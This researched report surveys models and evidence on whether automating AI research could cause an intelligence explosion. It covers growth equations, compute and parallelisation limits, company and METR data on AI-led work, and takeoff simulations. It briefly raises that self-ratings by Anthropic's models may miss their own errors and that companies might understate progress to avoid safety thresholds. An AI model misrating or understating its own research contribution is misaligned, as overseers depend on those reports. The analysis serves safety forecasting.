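Chan and colleagues work out how fast progress could accelerate after full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

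For the first doubling, they use an estimate that better software currently doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. The next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months. The pace has to increase tenfold, which takes log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings. Rounding this up to nine, they get

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. About two months later, the equation reaches infinity. Chan and colleagues do not expect that to happen, because r must fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits.

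The result depends on the gap between λ and β as well as their ratio, r. Two fields can have the same r but different gaps, and the gap determines how quickly doubling times shrink. The value of 1.40 for λ is suspiciously high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies yearly progress by about 2.6. Ho and Whitfill consider exponents above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, although they hope the ratio is more reliable.

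The table keeps r at 1.39 throughout and shows how the result changes with λ and with the length of the first doubling.

| λ | First doubling | Each later doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster | Efficiency gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 4.5 months | 76% | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.40 | 7.6 months | 76% | 29 months | 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 4.5 months | 82% | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
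| 0.50 | 4.5 months | 91% | 44 months | 15-million-fold |

The first doubling takes 7.6 months if efficiency triples each year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues use. In the last row, progress becomes ten times faster only after a gain in efficiency so large that physical limits might prevent it, so an r above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff.

The 17-month figure is conservative in one respect, because it assumes that automated research starts at today's pace. But Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Any jump in the pace when AI takes over the research would shorten every doubling in the table.

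### Can AI researchers make up for a lack of chips?

The 17-month calculation also leaves out the computation that researchers need for experiments. If the number of chips is fixed, a growing AI workforce has to share them. How much this slows progress depends on how easily research labour can replace computation, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

Ho and Whitfill first consider an elasticity of 1, at which research input is a product of powers. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computation for research, so computation made up 59% of the total. Counting only research staff, along with their shares in the company and a broader set of research costs, raises this to about 75%. Taking two-thirds as a middle value, they get

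research input = labour^(1/3) × computation^(2/3)

With computation fixed, doubling AI labour then raises research input by only 26%, and the effective r falls to a third of its original value. That gives 0.63 for language models and 0.42 for computer vision, so fully automated research would not keep accelerating in either field.

If labour replaces computation more easily than this, the penalty is smaller. At an elasticity above 1, the AI workforce eventually grows so large that the fixed stock of chips hardly matters, and the original condition of r above 1 applies. At an elasticity below 1, the stock of chips limits research input, though the limit is very high if the elasticity is only slightly below 1.

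Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changes in the price of computation relative to salaries from 2014 to 2024. When computation gets cheaper, a company that can easily use it in place of people will spend a larger share of its budget on computation. A company that needs both in fairly fixed proportions will spend a smaller share, since it can get the computation it needs for less.

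In their basic model, which counts all the computation available for research, labour and computation are substitutes. They are strong complements in their other model, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models.

The growth rates explain why this assumption matters so much. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, while the computation used to train leading language models grows about fivefold. If a laboratory's research computation grows in line with the supply of chips, it can run 3.3 times as many experiments of a fixed size each year as it did the year before. But if each experiment must use a fixed share of the computation in a leading training run, the number it can run falls by about a third each year, even though it uses far more chips.

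Better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments only if the experiments can stay the same size. Chan and colleagues note that a laboratory can also use the efficiency gain to train a more advanced model, and experiments that must keep up with that model become more demanding by the same factor. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1% of the computation of the largest training run. A laboratory that uses as much computation for experiments as for that run can do 100 of them, and it can still do only 100 after its algorithms improve a thousandfold.

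The evidence is mixed on how large experiments need to be. Researchers already use very small training runs to predict how larger ones will perform, and they might make these predictions more reliable. But some methods, like the transformer, help mostly at large scale, so small experiments could miss them. AI companies also have to decide what to test before better predictions are available, so their past spending may reflect how they worked around unreliable predictions rather than whether the predictions can be improved.

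Cunningham and colleagues consider Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and computation and compare the results. Varying the amount of AI labour would be cheaper than moving people between teams. Asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation or twice as much of both would be cheaper still. If doubling the researchers would help almost as much as doubling both, a lack of computation is probably not holding back progress.

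### How much research can run in parallel

Even with unlimited chips, some research steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Jones's equation has no such limit, so with enough researchers it allows progress at any speed.

This leads to absurd results if the workforce suddenly grows. With a thousand times as much research labour and λ = 1.40, progress would be about 16,000 times faster, and algorithmic efficiency would double in 12 minutes rather than the current 4.5 months. Even at λ = 0.5, it would double in about four days, less time than many experiments take. Economists developed the equation for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, so there is little reason to trust it this far outside that range.

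Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, uses the analogy of a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. They could not do this in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers they hired, because the engineers would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once, but someone would have to build it first.

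Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology. In this model, the research effort that counts is limited by whichever is scarcer: research inputs, such as researchers and chips, or the technology for dividing their work and combining the results. Trammell thinks a lack of inputs was usually the tighter limit in the past. If automation makes the number of researchers grow extremely fast, parallelisation technology could become a more important limit.

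A simple extension of Jones's equation limits how much AI labour can usefully work at once. Suppose this limit grows in proportion to A^q, while total AI labour still grows in proportion to A. If q is at least 1, the limit makes no difference in the long run. If q is below 1 and the limit already applies, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λq−β), so progress accelerates only if q is above 1/r.

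With Chan and colleagues' exponents, 1/r is about 0.72. At q = 0.8, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and progress takes about 55 months, instead of 17, to become ten times faster. At q = 0.72, growth is exponential, so the growth rate would not keep rising, though automation might have raised it at the start. At any lower q, progress slows. We can't infer q from data on past growth in efficiency and research effort, because human research teams may never have been large enough to reach the limit.

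Trammell describes two reasons why the limit would apply to AI research. First, training runs and experiments involve long sequences of calculations, each of which needs the previous result, so extra chips let a company run more experiments but do not shorten any of them. This is one reason why generation times have a minimum. Second, AI researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. A company could not avoid these problems by trying everything at once, because a model with ten trillion parameters has so many possible settings that storing them all would take a device vastly larger than the observable universe.

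Unlike people, new copies of an AI system can start with everything that earlier copies knew, and they can share code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects these advantages could greatly increase the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but only once. After that, the limit would have to keep rising as fast as the workforce, or nearly so, for the acceleration to continue at full strength. Anthropic's work on teams of AI agents is an early attempt to raise it.

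AI can also speed up research without adding more researchers. Individual systems could become better at choosing which experiments to run, so they need fewer rounds of trial and error. Companies might also train them to think in more varied ways. At present, copies of the same model tend to share biases, which makes a large team of them less useful than a team of equally able people with different ideas.

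Experiments may also get faster. Forethought points out that better algorithms have reduced the computation needed to train a model to a given level, so each round of research could take less time as AI improves. This would help most if researchers used the savings to finish sooner. If they trained larger models instead, as AI companies have often done, each round could take as long as before.

Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but argues that past growth rates are not enough to predict when. To measure what those rates leave out, Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed amount of time. Researchers could then see at what size extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and how much that size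 rises with better coordination tools.

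## What AI systems now contribute to AI research

In the feedback models, better AI supplies more research labour, which makes AI improve faster. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much research their own systems do, so we can start to check whether this link already exists.

People often confuse four measures of AI's contribution:

- Share of code is how much of a company's new code AI writes.
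- Share of tasks is how much of the research work AI does.
- Output per person is how much more each employee produces with AI than without it.
- Speed of overall progress is how fast the company's AI systems improve, compared with some earlier period.

AI could write nearly all of a company's code and still speed up its research only a little, if progress depends mostly on how many chips the company has for experiments.

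### Code and research tasks at Anthropic

According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. A headline from the technology news site The Decoder puts Claude's share at over 90%.

The amount of code has grown too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

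These numbers are a poor measure of productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued on its blog in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 useful lines a day, and AI adds 900 lines of code for charts and tests that nobody would have bothered with before. AI then writes 90% of the code, but the company gains almost nothing. People also have to check what AI writes, and The Decoder reports that this review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

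Anthropic's measure of research tasks is more informative. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Favaro and Wright sorted the company's model development work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and used ratings from Anthropic's own models to estimate how far AI had automated it. Between March and August 2026, the estimated share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

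As Tadepalli points out, Anthropic published only the totals, not the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't tell whether the 26% is mainly routine work or includes tasks that hold up progress. An AI system that rates work like its own may also miss the mistakes it makes when doing that work.

Weighting tasks by staff time is awkward when automation moves this quickly. Once AI takes over a task, people spend fewer hours on it, so up-to-date figures would give less weight to the tasks AI does best. Old figures avoid this problem but leave out new kinds of work.

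### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which OpenAI describes as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices the company charges customers, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Coding agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, equivalent to about one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the human total.

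Running time and spending measure how much AI the researchers use, and both would rise if agents simply spent longer on failed attempts. OpenAI also has some evidence about results from an AI classifier, which judged that agents succeeded at a growing proportion of tasks between January and July, across several levels of difficulty. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figures also leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which probably favours work that is easy to check.

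Researchers ask one another for technical help less often than they used to, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. Experiments per researcher reached a record high in August. However, OpenAI notes that its computing power has also grown a lot since 2025, so the agents may not account for all of the extra experiments.

### What 26% means for speed

A share of tasks can be turned into an upper bound on speed with Amdahl's law, the rule that the unimproved part of a job limits the whole. Suppose a project consists of 100 days of work that one researcher has to do in order. If AI does 26 days' worth in no time at all, 74 days remain:

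100 / 74 ≈ 1.35

The project finishes at most 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up would be slightly smaller, because someone has to give the AI instructions and check its work. If that takes a tenth of those 26 days, the project finishes 1.31 times as fast.

The bound was 1.01 in March, when AI led 1% of the work. It would be 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%, so the same increase in AI's share raises the bound more when the share is already large.

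But AI could speed up Anthropic's work by more than a factor of 1.35, because it also assists with work that people lead. If AI made the remaining 74 days of work go 1.5 times as fast, the whole project would finish about twice as fast.

Some of the remaining work might also run in parallel. If two people could split it evenly, the project would take 37 days and be finished 2.7 times as fast as before. The second person might be available because AI had taken over part of their job. This helps an urgent project more than the company as a whole. If everyone was already busy, the company has no more staff time than before, and each project still needs 74 days of one person's work. The company can therefore complete at most 1.35 times as many projects, however it assigns people to them.

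To get past that limit without more staff or faster work, it has to change the mix of work. For example, it could run many more AI-led experiments and spend less staff time choosing between them. In Tadepalli's model, where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the ceiling is

maximum speed-up = (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0, every project needs the same mix of tasks, and with α at 0.26 the formula gives the familiar ceiling of 1.35. Raising σ to 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline value, raises the ceiling to about 2.2. Reaching either ceiling would take unlimited AI labour.

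Better ideas could have a larger effect than their share of staff time suggests. For example, an hour spent deciding against a hopeless project can save months of work. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can sometimes predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. At OpenAI, however, high-level planning is still a minimal part of agents' output, and people set the research priorities.

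### Output per person

METR has run experiments and surveys on how much more people produce with AI, and Anthropic has asked its own staff. The table gives 95% intervals where available.

| Method | Date | People | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | February–June 2025 | 16 open-source developers | Tasks took 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) |
| Second trial, returning developers | From August 2025 | 10 open-source developers | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
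| Second trial, new developers | From August 2025 | 47 open-source developers | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| Analysis of work with Claude Code | January 2026 | 7 METR technical staff | Assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster |
| Anthropic staff poll | March 2026 | 130 research staff | About 4 times the output |
| METR survey | Published May 2026 | Users of AI tools, including METR staff | Work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much; 3 times the speed |

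The first trial covered 246 tasks in mature software projects that the developers had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

The second trial used the same method for more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Developers had the latest tools, and by then many open-source programmers had switched to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR (2026) considers the results unreliable because developers avoided working without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty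 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

This kind of selection could hide a large effect. Suppose AI makes half of a developer's work ten times as fast and does nothing for the other half. Work that took 100 hours now takes 55, so the developer is 1.8 times as fast overall. If the developer submits only tasks from the second half, the trial will show no benefit. Because of this selection, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low, but can't tell by how much.

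The other methods probably overstate the gain in productivity. The 13-fold figure comes from METR (2026), in which a researcher compared the time seven colleagues spent on tasks using Claude Code with the time the same tasks would have taken without it. The researcher believes the true gain was substantially lower, because people use AI for only part of their work and would have skipped some of those tasks without it.

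METR's survey (2026) separates speed from value for the same reason, and respondents reported a much larger gain in speed than in value. They thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

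According to gentic.news, the poll of Anthropic's research staff was about Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models at the time. There is good reason to doubt the fourfold median. METR (2026) had examined an earlier survey that Anthropic used in a February risk report and found that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to avoid relying on opinions by working from the amount of code. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the new code is as useful and concise as the old, an eightfold increase in code means coding agents alone made researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. A simple model gives a similar answer if it weights coding and other work equally, with output equal to the square root of their product. If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor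 of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Other METR staff disagree with Kwa. One person replied to Kwa that AI let their team test more product ideas, but that they found good ones only about as often as before. Another pointed out that if coding used to take half of researchers' time and every project needed a fixed amount of coding, even instant coding could at most double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. An eightfold increase would then mean that people had changed what they work on or were writing code they didn't need.

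The trials are the only evidence here with a proper comparison group. But they tested AI from 2025 on open-source software, so they can't rule out much larger gains for AI researchers using the models of late 2026. They are most useful as a warning about how unreliable people's estimates of their own speed-up can be.

### How much faster Anthropic's models improve

Even a correct figure for output per person isn't enough to work out how fast AI research progresses overall, because the research also needs computation. In the formula that Ho and Whitfill considered, labour has an exponent of one-third, so if computation is fixed, four times the labour raises research input only 1.6-fold, and doubling research input would take eight times the labour.

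Anthropic once used a far more cautious conversion, estimating that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that a 40-fold speed-up of labour would surely do much more than double the pace of progress, and guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough to double it.

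METR tried to measure progress at Anthropic directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use.

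Their main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier models were scored too low on the index, which would make the later improvement look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

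METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation.

If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If the pace rose to only 1.4 times the old one, the figure for all developers, the same calculation gives 1.3 times.

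With the one-third exponent, a 1.7-fold effect would require AI to have multiplied research labour about 4.6-fold, close to what Anthropic's staff reported in March. But AI led only 26% of the work in August, so people would have had to do the rest about 3.4 times as fast, or replace much of it with work that AI does well. This is possible, but it exceeds what METR's survey respondents reported for the value of their own work. A 1.3-fold effect needs only 2.2 times the labour, which fits the other evidence better. It is also possible that computation limits research less than the formula implies.

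### Company figures and outside checks

Companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate how useful their models are, but they may prefer to report slower progress if faster progress would trigger safety commitments. Cotra explains that Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met if progress reaches twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly caused the increase.

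In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga (2026), the company had become less confident in this judgment because its models scored too high on the task-based tests for these to measure further improvement. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a statement that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that the pace was 1.97 times the old one.

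METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who did not see the confidential evidence, thinks it already has.

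Outside access led to an upward correction of the public account, but not to an independent measurement, because METR relied on Anthropic's data. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. By contrast, data from outside experiments are open to anyone, but these experiments usually test older models, with participants who do different work.

### Evidence that would show feedback

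AI capability and research labour are probably already linked, at least at Anthropic, but the link might produce only a one-time increase in the pace of AI research.

Faster progress alone can't show that feedback will keep raising the growth rate. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and before AI wrote much of the leading companies' code. Another new training method could cause a similar speedup at any time.

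A better sign would be that AI's effect on the pace of research grows with each model generation. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast today and still does so after two more generations, feedback has stalled and the pace will level off unless something else changes. If the speedup rises to 2.5 times and then 4 times while computation and staff grow at the same rate as before, AI is raising the growth rate. If the share of AI-led work rose from 26% to 60% and progress didn't speed up, something else, such as computation or human judgment, would probably be the limit.

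Companies would have to publish more for anyone to check this. Chan and colleagues want them to report how much research AI systems produce, how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, and how spending divides between people, experiments and AI labour. The spending breakdown would help show how much progress comes from AI labour and how much from more chips.

The most direct test would be for a company to give some research teams its newest model and leave others with the previous one for several months. It could then compare how much each group improved training efficiency with the same number of people and chips. The teams would have to keep their results separate, or the slower group would benefit from the faster group's discoveries.

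Unplanned interruptions can also help, but people work around them. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, computation for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved enough work to other models to make up for about 85% of the drop. A study that looked only at Astra would have greatly overestimated how much research slowed.

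## Simulations of AI takeoff

The companies' data cover a period when people still led most of the research. To estimate what happens when AI does nearly all of it, forecasters have built simulations in which AI progress speeds up further progress. Each simulation fixes some inputs in advance and lets the others change as AI improves. Much of the disagreement between the forecasts comes from differences in which inputs are fixed.

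### Davidson's compute-centred model

Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* combined spending, chips and software in one simulation, which the blog Astral Codex Ten explains in detail. Spending on training follows its own trend until a "wake-up" date, then rises faster because investors recognise how valuable AI is. As AI improves, it does more of the work in chip design and software research, which raises effective compute and improves AI further. Research tasks combine through the constant-elasticity formula with an elasticity of about 0.67, so the tasks that AI can't yet do limit the gains from automating the rest.

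Davidson's central result was that going from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks would take about three years. Davidson expected superintelligence 1 to 12 months later. The timing depends heavily on how much more effective compute full automation needs than 20% automation. Davidson's range is 10 to a billion times as much, with about 10,000 times the most likely. The size of this gap can matter more than the feedback. If effective compute grew tenfold a year without any feedback, a 10-fold gap would take one year to cross, a 10,000-fold gap four years, and a billionfold gap nine.

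One of Davidson's examples shows why the last stretch could be fast. If 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson supposes that by the time AI can do all of this work, a doubling takes 100 times as much of it, or 4 million researcher-years. But a tenth of the computing power that trained such an AI could run 100 million copies of it, which would finish the work in about two weeks. (Davidson rounds this up to a month.) The example leaves out the computation that the copies would need for experiments.

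Astral Codex Ten changed the model's inputs and found that most changes moved the dates without removing the explosion. Two inputs, one for how well research runs in parallel and one for bottlenecks, could remove it, but only at values that seemed implausible. However, the model's "conservative" settings removed the explosion even with those two inputs at their usual values, so several moderately pessimistic assumptions can have the same effect as one extreme assumption.

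### A software explosion on a fixed number of chips

Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated a narrower case, a software intelligence explosion, in a 2025 study for Forethought. They start the simulation when AI has taken over all AI research, and they hold computing power fixed from then on. They assume a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900.

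The model is a version of Jones's equation in which research needs both labour and computation. S is the level of software, L is research labour and C is computation for experiments:

dS/dt = a × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)

Labour grows in proportion to S, while computation stays fixed. Each doubling of S multiplies the time the next doubling takes by 2^(β − λα), so progress accelerates if λα exceeds β. In this model, r is λα/β, which already includes the slowing effect of fixed computation.

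To represent physical limits, Davidson and Houlden lower r by the same amount with each doubling of software, until it reaches zero at a ceiling. They ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jump in the pace of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to research effort (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
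| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Number of times the pace doubles when labour doubles (λα) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With the central values, each doubling initially takes 97% as long as the one before. This is much weaker acceleration than in Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation, where each doubling takes 76% as long.

The estimate of the initial jump comes from several rough methods. AI researchers' estimates of the overall effect of so much extra labour implied that software progress would be about 10 times as fast. Their separate estimates for each source of speed-up gave a total of 28 times. The equation gives 15 times, combining a factor of 2.8 from the 30-fold increase in numbers with a factor of 5.5 from the 30-fold increase in thinking speed. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central value of 8, partly because weaker AI systems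 will already have found the easiest improvements.

The ceiling is even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI to automate research takes about 10^28 operations to train, compared with 10^24 for everything a person learns in a lifetime. Allowing for uncertainty, they conclude that AI training could become 100 to a million times as efficient before it matched human learning. They then multiply this by another 10,000 to 10 billion, because human learning is itself far from the limit. People see little data compared with the size of their brains, and they spend much of their lives learning things unrelated to research. These factors are largely guesses. Even the low end of the total is a millionfold gain, whereas the largest measured gain they cite is about a hundredfold over three years.

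### How much of the result comes from feedback

Davidson and Houlden report how often the simulations compress several years of AI progress into a short period. They define a year of progress as the recent yearly gain from chips and software together, roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute. They assume software provided half of this gain, so three years of progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software improvements.

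The last column shows a simpler case for comparison. It uses the same ranges for the initial jump and the ceiling, but the pace stays constant after the jump until software reaches the ceiling.

| Outcome | Share of simulations | Share with a jump but no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 3 years of progress within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
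| At least 10 years of progress within 1 year | 18% | 10% |
| At least 10 years of progress within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Feedback makes almost no difference to the chance of three years of progress in one year, because the pace falls after the jump in about 40% of the simulations, where r starts below 1, and rises at first in the others. Feedback matters much more for short bursts. It doubles the chance of three years of progress in four months and makes ten years of progress in four months possible.

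With every input at its central value, the jump cuts software's doubling time from 3 months to 11 days. Three years of progress then take about seven and a half months, compared with nine months if the pace stayed constant after the jump. The acceleration ends when software is a sixth of the way to the ceiling, because r has fallen to 1. After about two and a half years, AI has made six years of progress and software is improving no faster than today.

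Davidson and Houlden also tested two changes to the model. The first accounts for the time it takes to train each new system, which limits how quickly one generation can follow another. If research becomes twice as fast, training has to take half as long to keep up, so the company uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. Adding training time barely changes the results. In the second, AI gradually speeds up research over five years before full automation. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, probably because this version starts with a higher r and a more distant ceiling.

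Davidson and Houlden, using an estimate by Greenblatt, suggest that a million-fold increase in effective compute, or six years of progress, could take a company from 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts to 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking four times as fast. But they assume that each doubling of effective compute continues to improve AI as much as it has in the past. If the gains shrank, the same growth in effective compute would produce a less dramatic takeoff.

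### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

Holding computation fixed leaves out two other ways AI could speed up its own development. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) adds a feedback loop in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. It estimates how likely progress is to accelerate as each loop is added.

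| Loops included | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software | About 50% |
| Software and chip design | About 75% |
| Software, chip design and chip production | About 90% |

These are rough judgments, and they ignore regulation and other human decisions that might slow progress. The chances rise because, in this analysis, the r values of the loops add up. Suppose r is 0.6 for software and 0.7 for chip design. Neither loop would accelerate alone. But doubling the cumulative research effort on both raises software by 0.6 doublings and chips by 0.7, so the AI workforce they support doubles 1.3 times, which is enough to make the next doubling faster.

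A loop can contribute even if AI does only a small part of its work. If human and AI research effort combine as a product of powers and AI has a weight of 5%, the loop contributes 5% of its r. Forethought puts r for chip design at about 4, so a 5% weight would add 0.2. Adding this to a software loop's r of 0.9 would bring the total to 1.1, and progress would speed up instead of slowing down.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of research sectors, where progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. For example, better chips help software researchers, and better software helps chip designers. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates an economic loop. Growth accelerates if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the growing difficulty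 of finding ideas.

In one simulation based on recent trends in AI, software research is fully automated while AI does only 5% of the work in other sectors. The equations reach a singularity within six years. This can happen without robots running most of the economy, but only if the software loop is already close to the threshold. If r for software were 0.5, adding the 0.2 from the example above would still leave the total well below 1.

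The product-of-powers example also assumes that bottlenecks are weak. If research tasks are strong complements, automating 5% of them soon stops helping, because people still have to do the other 95%. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still become explosive, but only if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. We can't infer much about how quickly the loops operate from whether they add up to more than 1. A company can install new software in minutes, whereas a chip factory takes years to build, so a loop through chip production could be strong but slow.

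### Why efficiency alone isn't enough

Tadepalli's model does not start from full automation. It divides AI research into tasks, of which AI can do a growing share. The human staff and the computation for running AI researchers both stay fixed, while progress raises two things:

- Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computation produces on the tasks that AI can do.
- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do.

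The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 in the main version. Improving efficiency alone would eventually let the tasks left to people slow everything else, while improving capability alone would spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both to improve quickly enough, and the slower one determines how fast progress accelerates in the long run.

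Each condition has its own version of r. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides its growth rate, 0.92 log points a year, by that of research staff, 0.86. This gives returns of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1.

Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of all AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly AI is taking over longer tasks. Based on METR's records of how long people take on its tasks, each doubling of the time horizon appears to automate about 60% of the remaining human work. After removing the part of time-horizon growth that came from more computation, Tadepalli finds that the human share of the work shrinks by about 1.16 log points a year. Dividing this rate by the growth rate of research staff, and by 1 − 0.61 to allow for bottlenecks, gives capability returns of 3.45. This estimate assumes that real research has the same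 mix of short and long tasks as METR's test, which mostly contains tasks that a computer can score.

Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times:

| Which conditions hold | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both, so progress explodes | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli chose the input ranges to cover the published estimates, and nobody knows how likely each value is, so the 49% is not a forecast of the odds of an explosion. Other reasonable ranges would give a different percentage. The data also describe past AI development, which may not be a good guide to research that AI mostly does itself.

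The result depends heavily on which measure of efficiency is right. Tadepalli combines four estimates. The one based on the price of running AI models would give returns of 1.36 on its own, while the one that counts only improvements whose value doesn't depend on scale would give about 0.1. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth explode, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

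An explosion in this model can also be very gradual. If the slower of the two returns is 1.07, in the long run each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the growth rate by only 5%. The model gives no dates, and it leaves out the computation researchers need for experiments. It treats better-than-human research judgment as only a gain in efficiency on tasks AI can already do, so it may miss an explosion that comes from AI making much better decisions than people.

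### The shrinking doubling times behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project makes more detailed forecasts. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might progress from 2025 onward, with a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. When they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely year, although their median forecasts were somewhat later.

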